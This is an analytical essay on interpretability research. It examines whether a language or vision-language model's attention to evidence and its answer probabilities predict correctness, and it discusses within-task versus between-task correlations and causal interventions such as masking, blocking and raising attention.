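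Attention weights don't change when the same model reads the same text again, so measurement error here is mostly variation due to wording. A researcher could estimate it by paraphrasing each question and computing the statistic on both versions. A reliability of 0.09 would mean the two versions' values correlate at 0.09 within a task. Even then, removing all the noise would raise the statistic's within-task correlation with correctness only from 0.05 to 0.17.

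The number of tasks determines how precisely we can estimate the between-task slope. With ten tasks, its 95% confidence interval in the example runs from 0.16 to 0.38, well above the within-task slope of 0.023. With five tasks, it runs from 0.03 to 0.51, so the two slopes could be almost equal. These intervals are approximate and assume that the tasks are independent.

A useful statistic can have an average within-task correlation near zero if the correlation is positive on some tasks and negative on others. For example, if it is 0.35 on half the tasks and −0.25 on the other half, the average is 0.05. With 500 items per task, chance would typically move each correlation by only about 0.04, so estimating each task separately would easily reveal the pattern. The lookback ratio changed direction in this way between TriviaQA and MATH. Someone with graded examples from one kind of question could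 still use such a statistic for questions of that kind.

### The ceiling for sampled answers

Models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can answer a question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, show this for a programming problem that asks whether two strings contain the same characters. One version of a 7-billion-parameter model solved it in one of four attempts and another version in three of four. They picked the problem as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such variation is.

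No statistic computed on the question can predict the outcome of this random choice. The best it can do is to equal the model's probability of success on each question. If these probabilities have an average of $\bar p$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, the highest possible correlation with the grade of a single answer is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_p}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}}$$

If the probabilities average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.2 / 0.49 = 0.41. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74 if the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for values between 0 and 1. A mediocre statistic and a perfect one can therefore have the same AUROC, depending on how random the answers are.

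Sampling several answers to each question and averaging their grades raises the ceiling:

| Answers per question | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.93 |

A task average covers hundreds or thousands of answers, so this randomness hardly affects it. A perfect predictor could have a correlation of 0.41 within tasks and nearly 1 between them. But sampling can't easily explain a within-task correlation as low as 0.05. A perfect predictor would score that low only if the success probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.02, meaning all the questions in a task were almost equally hard.

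Randomness in the grades, unlike noise in the statistic, does not change the slope on average. If a predictor equals the success probability, its slope is 1 at both levels, even though the correlations differ. This is another reason to report slopes.

### Attention to relevant objects

*AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an older study of questions about images, allows a comparison at several levels with actual attention weights. It divides each question into simple operations and marks the image regions each operation needs. For the question "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", the regions are the jeans, the girl and the bag. The study has 1,422 questions about 987 photographs.

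Their attention score is a location statistic. If $A(x)$ is the attention at point $x$ of the image, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of attention over the whole image, the score for a box $B$ is

$$\text{score}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\frac{A(x)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A score of 2 means that attention inside the box averages two standard deviations above the image's mean. Depending on the operation, the researchers took the highest score among the relevant boxes or averaged over groups of boxes.

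The researchers compared four attention mechanisms in a model called UpDown. Two divide attention among detected objects and two among positions in the image. Each pair consists of an older "soft" version and a transformer version. They also recorded the eye movements of 20 people answering the same questions.

*Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, gives results for eight operations. The table averages these results, weighting each operation equally. Performance is the score a model gave the correct answer or, for people, the share who answered correctly. The last two columns give the correlation between attention and performance across questions, computed separately for each operation.

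| Attention | Attention score | Performance | Average correlation | Range over operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.01 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| Objects, soft | 1.88 | 0.56 | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.33 |
| Objects, transformer | 1.77 | 0.56 | 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.30 |
| Positions, soft | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.17 to 0.24 |
| Positions, transformer | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.04 | −0.15 to 0.27 |

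Humans have the highest averages for both attention and performance, followed by the object-based mechanisms and then the position-based ones. Across the four machine mechanisms, average attention and average performance correlate at 0.97. But these four points form two tight pairs, so the correlation reflects only that the object-based pair did better on both measures.

The two pairs also receive different inputs. The object-based mechanisms work with descriptions of detected objects, which might help a model answer correctly even if its attention were no better. This confounds comparisons between mechanisms, but it can't affect comparisons between questions that use the same mechanism.

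In that comparison, the correlation is weak, averaging 0.12 to 0.13 for object-based attention and close to zero for position-based attention. One correlation that Chen and colleagues mark as statistically significant is only 0.06. Their conclusion that, in general, attention accuracy strongly correlates with performance fits the ranking of the mechanisms much better than it fits the results for single questions.

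Grouping the questions by operation gives yet another result. For object-based soft attention, attention and performance correlate at −0.63 across the eight operations. This negative correlation comes from one operation, "query", which asks for a property of an object, such as the color of a table. "Query" has the highest attention score (3.24) and the lowest performance (0.29). Without it, the correlation is almost exactly zero.

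Yet "query" is also the operation for which attention best predicts performance between questions, with a correlation of 0.33. Among "query" questions, high attention is a moderately good sign, although a user judging by the averages of the eight operations would expect it to signal a wrong answer. Two other models in the supplement to the 2020 study also combine high attention with low performance on "query", so this pattern isn't unique to UpDown.

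Chen and colleagues suggest that "query" is hard because models are bad at recognising what they attend to. The answer format probably contributes too. A model can guess between yes and no when asked whether a scene contains a bag or a woman, but it must choose among many colors when asked what color a table is. Human performance varies much less between operations, from 0.63 to 0.73. This fits both explanations, because people recognise objects better and need to guess less often.

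A question usually contains several operations, so the same question enters more than one average, and the groups are not independent either. The correlation of −0.63 is therefore a useful example of how grouping can reverse a relation, but it is weak evidence about other sets of questions.

The study also gives examples of why attention predicts individual answers poorly. One model answered a question about a paper bowl correctly with little attention to the bowl, perhaps because paper bowls are rare in the data. Another answer was right because the model attended to a different boy who also wasn't wearing glasses. In other cases, a model attended to the relevant person but failed to recognise that he was a policeman. Averages over many questions hide these cases by mixing them with answers for which attention mattered.

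### The probability of an answer

Zenn and Geiping compared levels much more systematically, but they studied the probability of a whole answer, not token importance. They used six benchmarks and eight decoding methods, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Most have a setting that can make the output more or less probable.

| What they compared | Are more probable answers more often right? |
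|---|---|
| Answers to different questions in a benchmark | Usually |
| Repeated answers to one question | Not on average, except in mathematics |
| Different settings of one decoding method | No consistent relation |
| Different decoding methods | No consistent relation |

Questions here correspond to tasks in the constructed examples. An answer's probability is positively related to its correctness across questions, but there is almost no relation within a question, so the overall relation probably reflects how hard each question is. An easy question tends to get an answer that is both probable and right. Changing the decoding method can make an answer more probable without making the question easier.

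Answer length may strengthen the relation across questions, since hard questions tend to get longer answers and longer answers tend to have lower probabilities.

Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers to each question and computed the rank correlation between probability and correctness within each question. On most benchmarks, these correlations were spread evenly around zero. Estimates from 32 answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 even if the true correlation were zero, so some of the spread is due to chance. If the observed spread were clearly wider than that, the relation would be positive for some questions and negative for others, rather than absent.

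The correlation between probability and correctness tended to be more positive for questions that the model answered correctly more often, although the results varied widely. Combinations of benchmark, model and decoding method with higher accuracy also tended to show a stronger relation, with correlations of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for models with further training. Probability therefore seems least reliable on the tasks where a model makes the most mistakes.

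Whether more probable answers are more often right can depend on the type of model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about how to write its answer, base models were right less often when their answers were more probable. The relation was weak but positive for models that had received further training, so averaging over both types would have hidden the difference.

The absence of a relation within questions matters for voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and choosing the most frequent one. When Zenn and Geiping gave more probable answers a larger vote, accuracy was often lower than when they counted all answers equally.

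### Tokenizers and code

The same difference between levels can appear when researchers compare models. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) studies tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, using 1.27-billion-parameter models trained with the same architecture and data but different tokenizers. Its measures describe where token boundaries fall, not how much weight a model gives each token, so they aren't token-importance statistics.

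One measure of how well a tokenizer aligns with code is the share of a program's smallest units, such as names and operators, whose edges match token boundaries. Across 19 models, this share had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on MBPP, a set of Python programming problems. That correlation between models doesn't establish that a given model is more likely to solve a problem when its tokenizer splits the text along these edges.

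Meister tested this directly by comparing models on the same problem. A conditional logistic regression controlled for the difficulty of each problem, and a term for each model controlled for its general ability. The analysis covered nine measures of how each tokenizer splits code, computed on both the problem text and the reference solution. None of the 53 regressions found a significant relation, and neither did a second test with five publicly available code models.

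This test can detect only effects that differ from problem to problem, because the term for general ability removes anything that makes a model better on all problems equally. If neat tokenization helped equally on all problems, the benefit would appear in the models' averages but not in the comparison within problems. The null result therefore counts against using alignment to predict which problems a model will solve, but by itself it doesn't rule out a general benefit.

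Other results make a general benefit from alignment unlikely. Tokenizers with better alignment also tended to handle line breaks differently. The correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.65 across 20 models, but it fell to 0.26 after adjusting for the number of tokens that contain a line break, in the 18 models that allowed the adjustment. Among seven tokenizers that prepared the text the same way before splitting it, the correlation was −0.25, though seven is too few to establish its sign.

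Two of the tokenizers differed only in whether a token could extend across a line break. The model whose tokens could cross line breaks solved 1.6% of the MBPP problems, while the other solved 21.6%, even though their alignment was almost identical. Retraining a model with a different random seed typically changed its MBPP score by about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The handling of line breaks is a plausible confounder that could have produced most of the relation between models.

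Combining benchmarks can create a false relation between alignment and accuracy even when the regression corrects for ability. If a model is better at MBPP than at HumanEval, another set of programming problems, one ability term can't fit both results. Since alignment also differs between the two sets, the regression may attribute the leftover difference in accuracy to alignment. Meister found that a single ability term fitted significantly worse in all 18 combined tests and used a separate term for each benchmark instead. A study that pools attention statistics from several models and tasks similarly needs a separate intercept for each combination of model and task.

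Averaging can also hide a relation that exists within groups. Meister compared how many tokens each tokenizer uses per word with how badly the model predicts text. Within a language, more tokens per word usually went with worse prediction (median rank correlation of 0.39 across tokenizers). When Meister averaged both measures over the 31 languages in the models' training data, the correlation was only 0.22 and not significant.

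Meister attributes this to differences between languages, since some are much harder to predict than others. But every tokenizer's average covers the same 31 languages, so these differences add the same amount to each average and can't change the ranking. A more likely reason is that the average number of tokens per word depends mostly on a few languages that some tokenizers split into far more pieces than others do.

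The choice of languages can reverse the sign of the correlation. When the study averaged prediction over 215 languages, most of them absent from the training data, but still counted tokens per word on the original 31, the correlation was −0.57. Models whose tokenizers used more tokens per word tended to predict text better. According to Meister, tokenizers specialised in the training languages split unfamiliar text into very short pieces, for which the models make cautious predictions, while tokenizers with a broader vocabulary produce longer pieces, for which the models make confident but wrong predictions. The between-group relation therefore depends on which items are averaged, and a task average of an attention statistic could change similarly when a benchmark adds a new kind of question.

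## Testing cause by changing what the model attends to

A correlation between attention and correctness, whether within tasks or between them, doesn't establish that attention affects the answer. A clearly printed total on a receipt may attract attention and also be easy to read, so the model might answer correctly even with weaker attention. Controlling for length or difficulty doesn't remove shared causes that researchers haven't thought of or measured.

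The answer can also affect the attention. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, asked vision-language models to name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. In one example, attention to the image rose when the model wrote "strawberry". It was still high at the next step, when the model processed that word and only had to add a full stop. An average over the answer's tokens therefore includes attention that came too late to influence the word.

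### Three interventions and their controls

Researchers can test for a causal effect by intervening and checking whether the answers change. One intervention, masking, hides the evidence, for example by covering part of an image or deleting a sentence. Masking tests whether the model needs the evidence, but not which attention weights matter, because no setting of the weights can recover the removed information.

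Blocking leaves the evidence in place and sets the attention weights on it to zero. Researchers often do this by replacing the raw scores with minus infinity before softmax.

Raising attention multiplies the weights on chosen tokens by a factor $\beta$ and rescales all the weights. If the tokens had a share $s$ of the attention, their new share is

$$s' = \frac{\beta s}{1-s+\beta s}$$

Multiplying an attention share of 0.05 by 23 and renormalizing gives a new share of 0.55. A gentler alternative is to highlight the relevant text in the prompt without directly editing the attention weights.

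These interventions have side effects. A mask puts an unusual blank area in the picture, and blocking attention to some tokens moves attention weight onto others. A matched control measures such effects by applying the same treatment to something irrelevant. Suppose masking the evidence lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%, and masking an equal area elsewhere lowers it to 70%. Only the 20-point difference between the two masks is specific to the evidence. For blocking, the control should remove the same amount of attention, since blocking tokens with 1% of the weight disturbs a model less than blocking tokens with 20%.

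### Training attention toward the evidence

In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, on 903 questions about images, a model's attention tended to match the evidence poorly when its answer was wrong. They then trained models to attend to the evidence and measured whether accuracy rose.

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Their method, EASE, adds a penalty for attention that differs from a target. The target puts most of the weight on boxes around the evidence and spreads 10% evenly over the image:

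$$\text{penalty} = \sum_v P_{\text{model}}(v)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{model}}(v)}{P_{\text{target}}(v)}$$

Here $v$ indexes the image tokens, and $P_{\text{model}}$ is a response token's attention distribution over them, averaged over the heads of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The penalty applies only to responses that earned a reward. The model needs no boxes after training.

Across 11 benchmarks, EASE raised the average score from 75.7 to 78.8 for Qwen3-VL-4B, from 70.5 to 73.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 78.4 to 80.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with the same training without the penalty. The gain depended on where the boxes were. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 81.8 with EASE, 79.6 without it and 76.2 with boxes of the same size in random places. Applying the penalty to wrong responses as well gave 78.4, slightly worse than no penalty.

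Training can also change how earlier layers represent the image, so these gains don't isolate the effect of attention. Hu and colleagues therefore tested the trained models on 1,000 new questions with masking and blocking. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Condition | Without EASE | With EASE |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Evidence masked | 19.6 | 10.9 |
| Equal area masked elsewhere | 73.4 | 76.1 |
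| Attention to evidence suppressed in one layer | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Equal attention suppressed elsewhere | 77.6 | 80.5 |
| Question without the image | 12.8 | 12.5 |

Masking the evidence lowered the EASE model's accuracy by 65.2 points more than masking an equal area elsewhere, compared with 53.8 points for the model without EASE. Hu and colleagues report that masking the evidence also turned more of the EASE model's correct answers into incorrect ones, but they don't give the counts. Based on the accuracies, at least 714 of 823 correct answers became incorrect with EASE, and at least 594 of 790 without it. When an equal area elsewhere was masked, at least 62 became incorrect with EASE and at least 56 without it.

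When the evidence was hidden, the EASE model did no better than with no image. The other model still answered some questions from the rest of the image. EASE thus makes a model depend more on the marked evidence, which helps when that evidence is visible.

Suppressing attention had a much smaller effect than masking: 6.1 points with EASE and 2.8 without it, after subtracting the matched control. The intervention covers only one layer, and the model can still attend to the evidence in the others. But suppression removed EASE's 3.3-point lead, while the matched control left a lead of 2.9 points. This suggests that EASE's gain depends on attention to the evidence in that layer. The differences are only a few points, so sampling error could account for part of the pattern.

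### Blocking the image at different moments

Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the whole image at different stages of the answer, using two methods. The first blocked it only for the token the model was currently processing, so earlier tokens could still pass on any information they had picked up from the image. The stricter method blocked it for every token after the image. Without any blocking, all four models named about 65% of the fruits correctly.

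| Model | Strict block before the name | Block of current token at the name | Strict block at the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 69.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.5 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 46.7 | 28.5 |

Blocking the image while the model wrote "The fruit in the image is" did not reduce accuracy, but blocking it during the next word cut accuracy sharply. The earlier block is a good control because it removes the same connections at a different time. The comparison also shows that accuracy here depended on a single step, which an average over the whole answer could hide.

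For the two 7B models, the stricter block lowered accuracy by another 18 points, so blocking only the current token would have underestimated how much these models rely on the image. The smallest model did worse with the weaker block than with the stricter one, because it more often said there was no fruit or inserted a word from the puzzle, as in "fruit in the image is money". Its errors therefore partly reflect how it reacts to the block itself.

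Accuracy didn't fall to zero under the strict block. LLaVA-OneVision-7B often guessed "apple" or "banana", which were sometimes right. The Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves once the block had ended.

The experiment also tested an attention sink, the first token of the text, which received about 30% of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's attention in one example. Blocking that token throughout the answer raised fruit accuracy from 64.9% to 71.1%, mostly because the model attempted every question instead of 94% of them. The model evidently did not need the token to identify the fruit, despite the token's large weight.

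### Raising attention

A harder task paired a picture with a caption that contradicted it, for example about whether a zebra was facing the photographer. The model had to state both what the picture showed and what the caption claimed. When it began to state one of these, Gupta and colleagues raised its attention to that source. The table gives the percentage of questions for which both statements were right.

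| Model | Unchanged | Raised at the right moments | Image attention always raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3 | 49.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5 | 37.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 53.4 | 16.1 |

LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained most, and it had attended mainly to the caption even when describing the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already attended to the right source at each step and gained little. In this comparison, the models' natural attention patterns correctly predicted which would benefit more. Raising image attention throughout the answer is an imperfect control because it lasts longer than the intervention and never raises attention to the caption. A closer control would raise attention to the wrong source at the same two moments.

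*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab et al., 2025) tested 18 ways of changing models' attention while they counted objects. In some of these, a separate program found the objects, and the researchers then doubled the attention to them and halved the attention to the background. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial images with textured backgrounds.

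| Change | Correct counts |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Image attention halved in all layers | 10% |
| Image attention doubled in all layers | 7% |
| Progressively more image attention | 37% |
| Progressively less image attention | 37% |
| Objects raised and background lowered, late layers | 35% |
| Objects raised and background lowered, middle layers | 10% |
| Almost no attention to anything but the image | 0% |

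Sengupta and colleagues conclude that guidance from the object masks is critical to a reliable intervention, but the evidence for this is weak. Two opposite changes that used no masks each gained four points, while raising attention to the objects in late layers gained two. The same masked intervention raised Qwen's accuracy on natural photographs from 22% to 26%, but many of the scores on that test suggest it may have used about 50 images, in which case the gain would be two images. Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy fell slightly on both kinds of image. None of the 18 changes raised attention to an equal number of randomly chosen patches, which would be the matched control.

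Halving and doubling image attention both greatly reduced performance, so the model's usual level seems to suit the rest of its computation. Later layers have learned to use the normal outputs of earlier layers, and a large change can give them inputs unlike any from training. Better attention to the objects might help the model count, but the harm from this disturbance can outweigh the benefit and hide it.

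The last row is an extreme case in which the model could hardly attend to the question, so its failure doesn't show whether attention to the image helps counting. To help separate an intervention's intended effect from general disruption, researchers could test several strengths of it and check that the model can still answer questions that don't depend on the altered tokens.

### Highlighting what the model already attends to

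Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SELFELICIT*, avoided changing the weights. Their method first gives the model a text and a question, and records its attention as it is about to answer. Each sentence receives a score $e_i$, the average attention per token over the last half of the layers. The program then highlights every sentence for which

$$e_i \ge 0.5\,\max_j e_j$$

If three sentences scored 6, 4 and 2, the method would highlight the first two. The model then gets the question again, with markers around those sentences and a note that they contain important evidence.

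One question was which South Australian city includes the cricketer Walter Giffen's home suburb. The model first answered "Norwood", which is the suburb. With the sentence "Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide" highlighted, it answered "Adelaide".

Liu and colleagues tested six models on four sets of questions and report gains of 5.0–11.7% over asking directly. The average exact-match score across the 24 combinations rose from 66.1 to 69.6, although Mistral-7B's score on news articles fell slightly. Highlighting the entire text gave 66.5, so the markers and the extra instruction explain little of the gain by themselves.

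A comparison of layers tests whether the choice of sentences matters, which that control does not. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, attention in the first quarter of the layers located evidence sentences only a little better than chance (AUROC 0.59), and the resulting highlights gave a score of 61.9. Attention in the last half of the layers located them much better (AUROC 0.92), and the score was 64.9.

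In the deeper layers, the models attended strongly to the evidence even when they answered incorrectly, as *Seeing but Not Believing* found for images. The highlighted sentences therefore already received a lot of attention. Highlighting might raise that attention further, or it might change how the model later uses the information. The improvement in accuracy doesn't show which happened, because highlighting changed the prompt itself.

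### Do large attention weights mark large effects?

*Deneb-Vritra* compares the size of attention weights with the size of their effects, whereas the interventions so far compare accuracy before and after a change. It studies Laya, a small model that chooses between options without writing any text. Each option has a name and a description. The researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, for example by labeling technical problems "billing", and counted how often the model wrongly followed the name.

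One version of Laya made this mistake on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each option's marker token to its name in layers 14–17 lowered the rate to 16.2%. As controls, the researchers blocked other connections, such as those from the markers to the question or to the other options, and none of these changed the rate by more than 5.9 points. With the names in their proper places, accuracy was 90.0% with the main block and 90.3% without it. This is strong evidence that attention to the names in these layers causes the mistake.

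The researchers repeated the block in 13 windows of four layers and compared each effect with the attention the names received in that window. The rank correlation was 0.73. But neighboring windows share two layers, and the 28 layers contain only seven windows that don't overlap. With seven independent points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.96.

Across the 448 individual heads, the rank correlation between attention to the names and the effect of disabling the head was 0.01, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.11. Part of the gap between this and the 0.73 for layers may come from the different interventions used. The test on layers blocked only the connections to the names, whereas the test on heads replaced each head's entire output with an average, including any information from other tokens.

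Disabling any single head changed the rate by at most 8.8 points, because many heads attend to the names. Disabling one can therefore have little effect even if the model relies on them together. The same can happen with paragraphs that repeat the same fact.

A second version of Laya, trained partly on options with altered names, spread its attention to the names across the layers in almost the same way as the first (rank correlation 0.96). But it followed the wrong name on 10.9% of 951 questions, compared with 58.8% for the first version. When the researchers blocked its attention to the descriptions, the rate rose to more than half. The second version was therefore still reading the names, but the descriptions had more influence on its choice, a difference that could not be detected from attention to the names alone.

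Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, made a similar comparison using internal features instead of attention. They identified active "concepts" with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features, only a few of which are active at once. They measured how much the concepts behind a direct answer overlapped with those active after the model had written out its reasoning. Then they removed the shared concepts from the direct-answer run and recorded how much the answer's probability fell.

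Removing equal numbers of other active concepts had almost no effect, so the shared concepts mattered. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted how much they mattered. Wang and colleagues describe the correlations as negligible to weak. Among the cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected if overlap and effect were unrelated. If both measures follow normal distributions, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

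### From an average gain to individual errors

Changing what a model attends to can raise its accuracy even if natural differences in attention barely predict whether it answers correctly. The same effect produces a weaker correlation when attention varies less, as with the slopes within and between tasks.

In the task with contradictory captions, raising attention to the image at the right moments increased LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy at reporting what the picture shows from 24.3% to 52.9%. The intervention made the weight on each image token about 11 times as large. If this raised the image's share of attention from 5% to 55%, and the effect is linear, the slope is 0.286 / 0.50 = 0.57. Correctness has a standard deviation of 0.43. If the image's natural share varied between questions with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and nothing else linked it to correctness, the correlation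 would be 0.57 × 0.02 / 0.43 = 0.03. The starting share and the natural variation are invented, and the true effect may be steeper near the usual level of attention. But the intervention changes attention much more than it normally varies, so it can raise accuracy a lot even if natural differences in attention barely predict correctness.

An average gain also doesn't show how many answers changed. A rise of 3 points could mean that 3% of the answers improved and none got worse, or that 10% improved and 7% got worse. In the second case, more attention to the evidence would be a good sign for some questions and a bad one for others. Counting the answers that improved and those that got worse separately would distinguish the two cases.

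A more direct test would measure, for each question, how much the model normally attends to the evidence and how far the answer's probability falls when researchers block that attention. If more attention went with a larger fall, attention would at least indicate how much the answer depends on the evidence. That would not be enough to predict errors, because a model that misreads a figure can depend on it just as heavily as one that reads it correctly.
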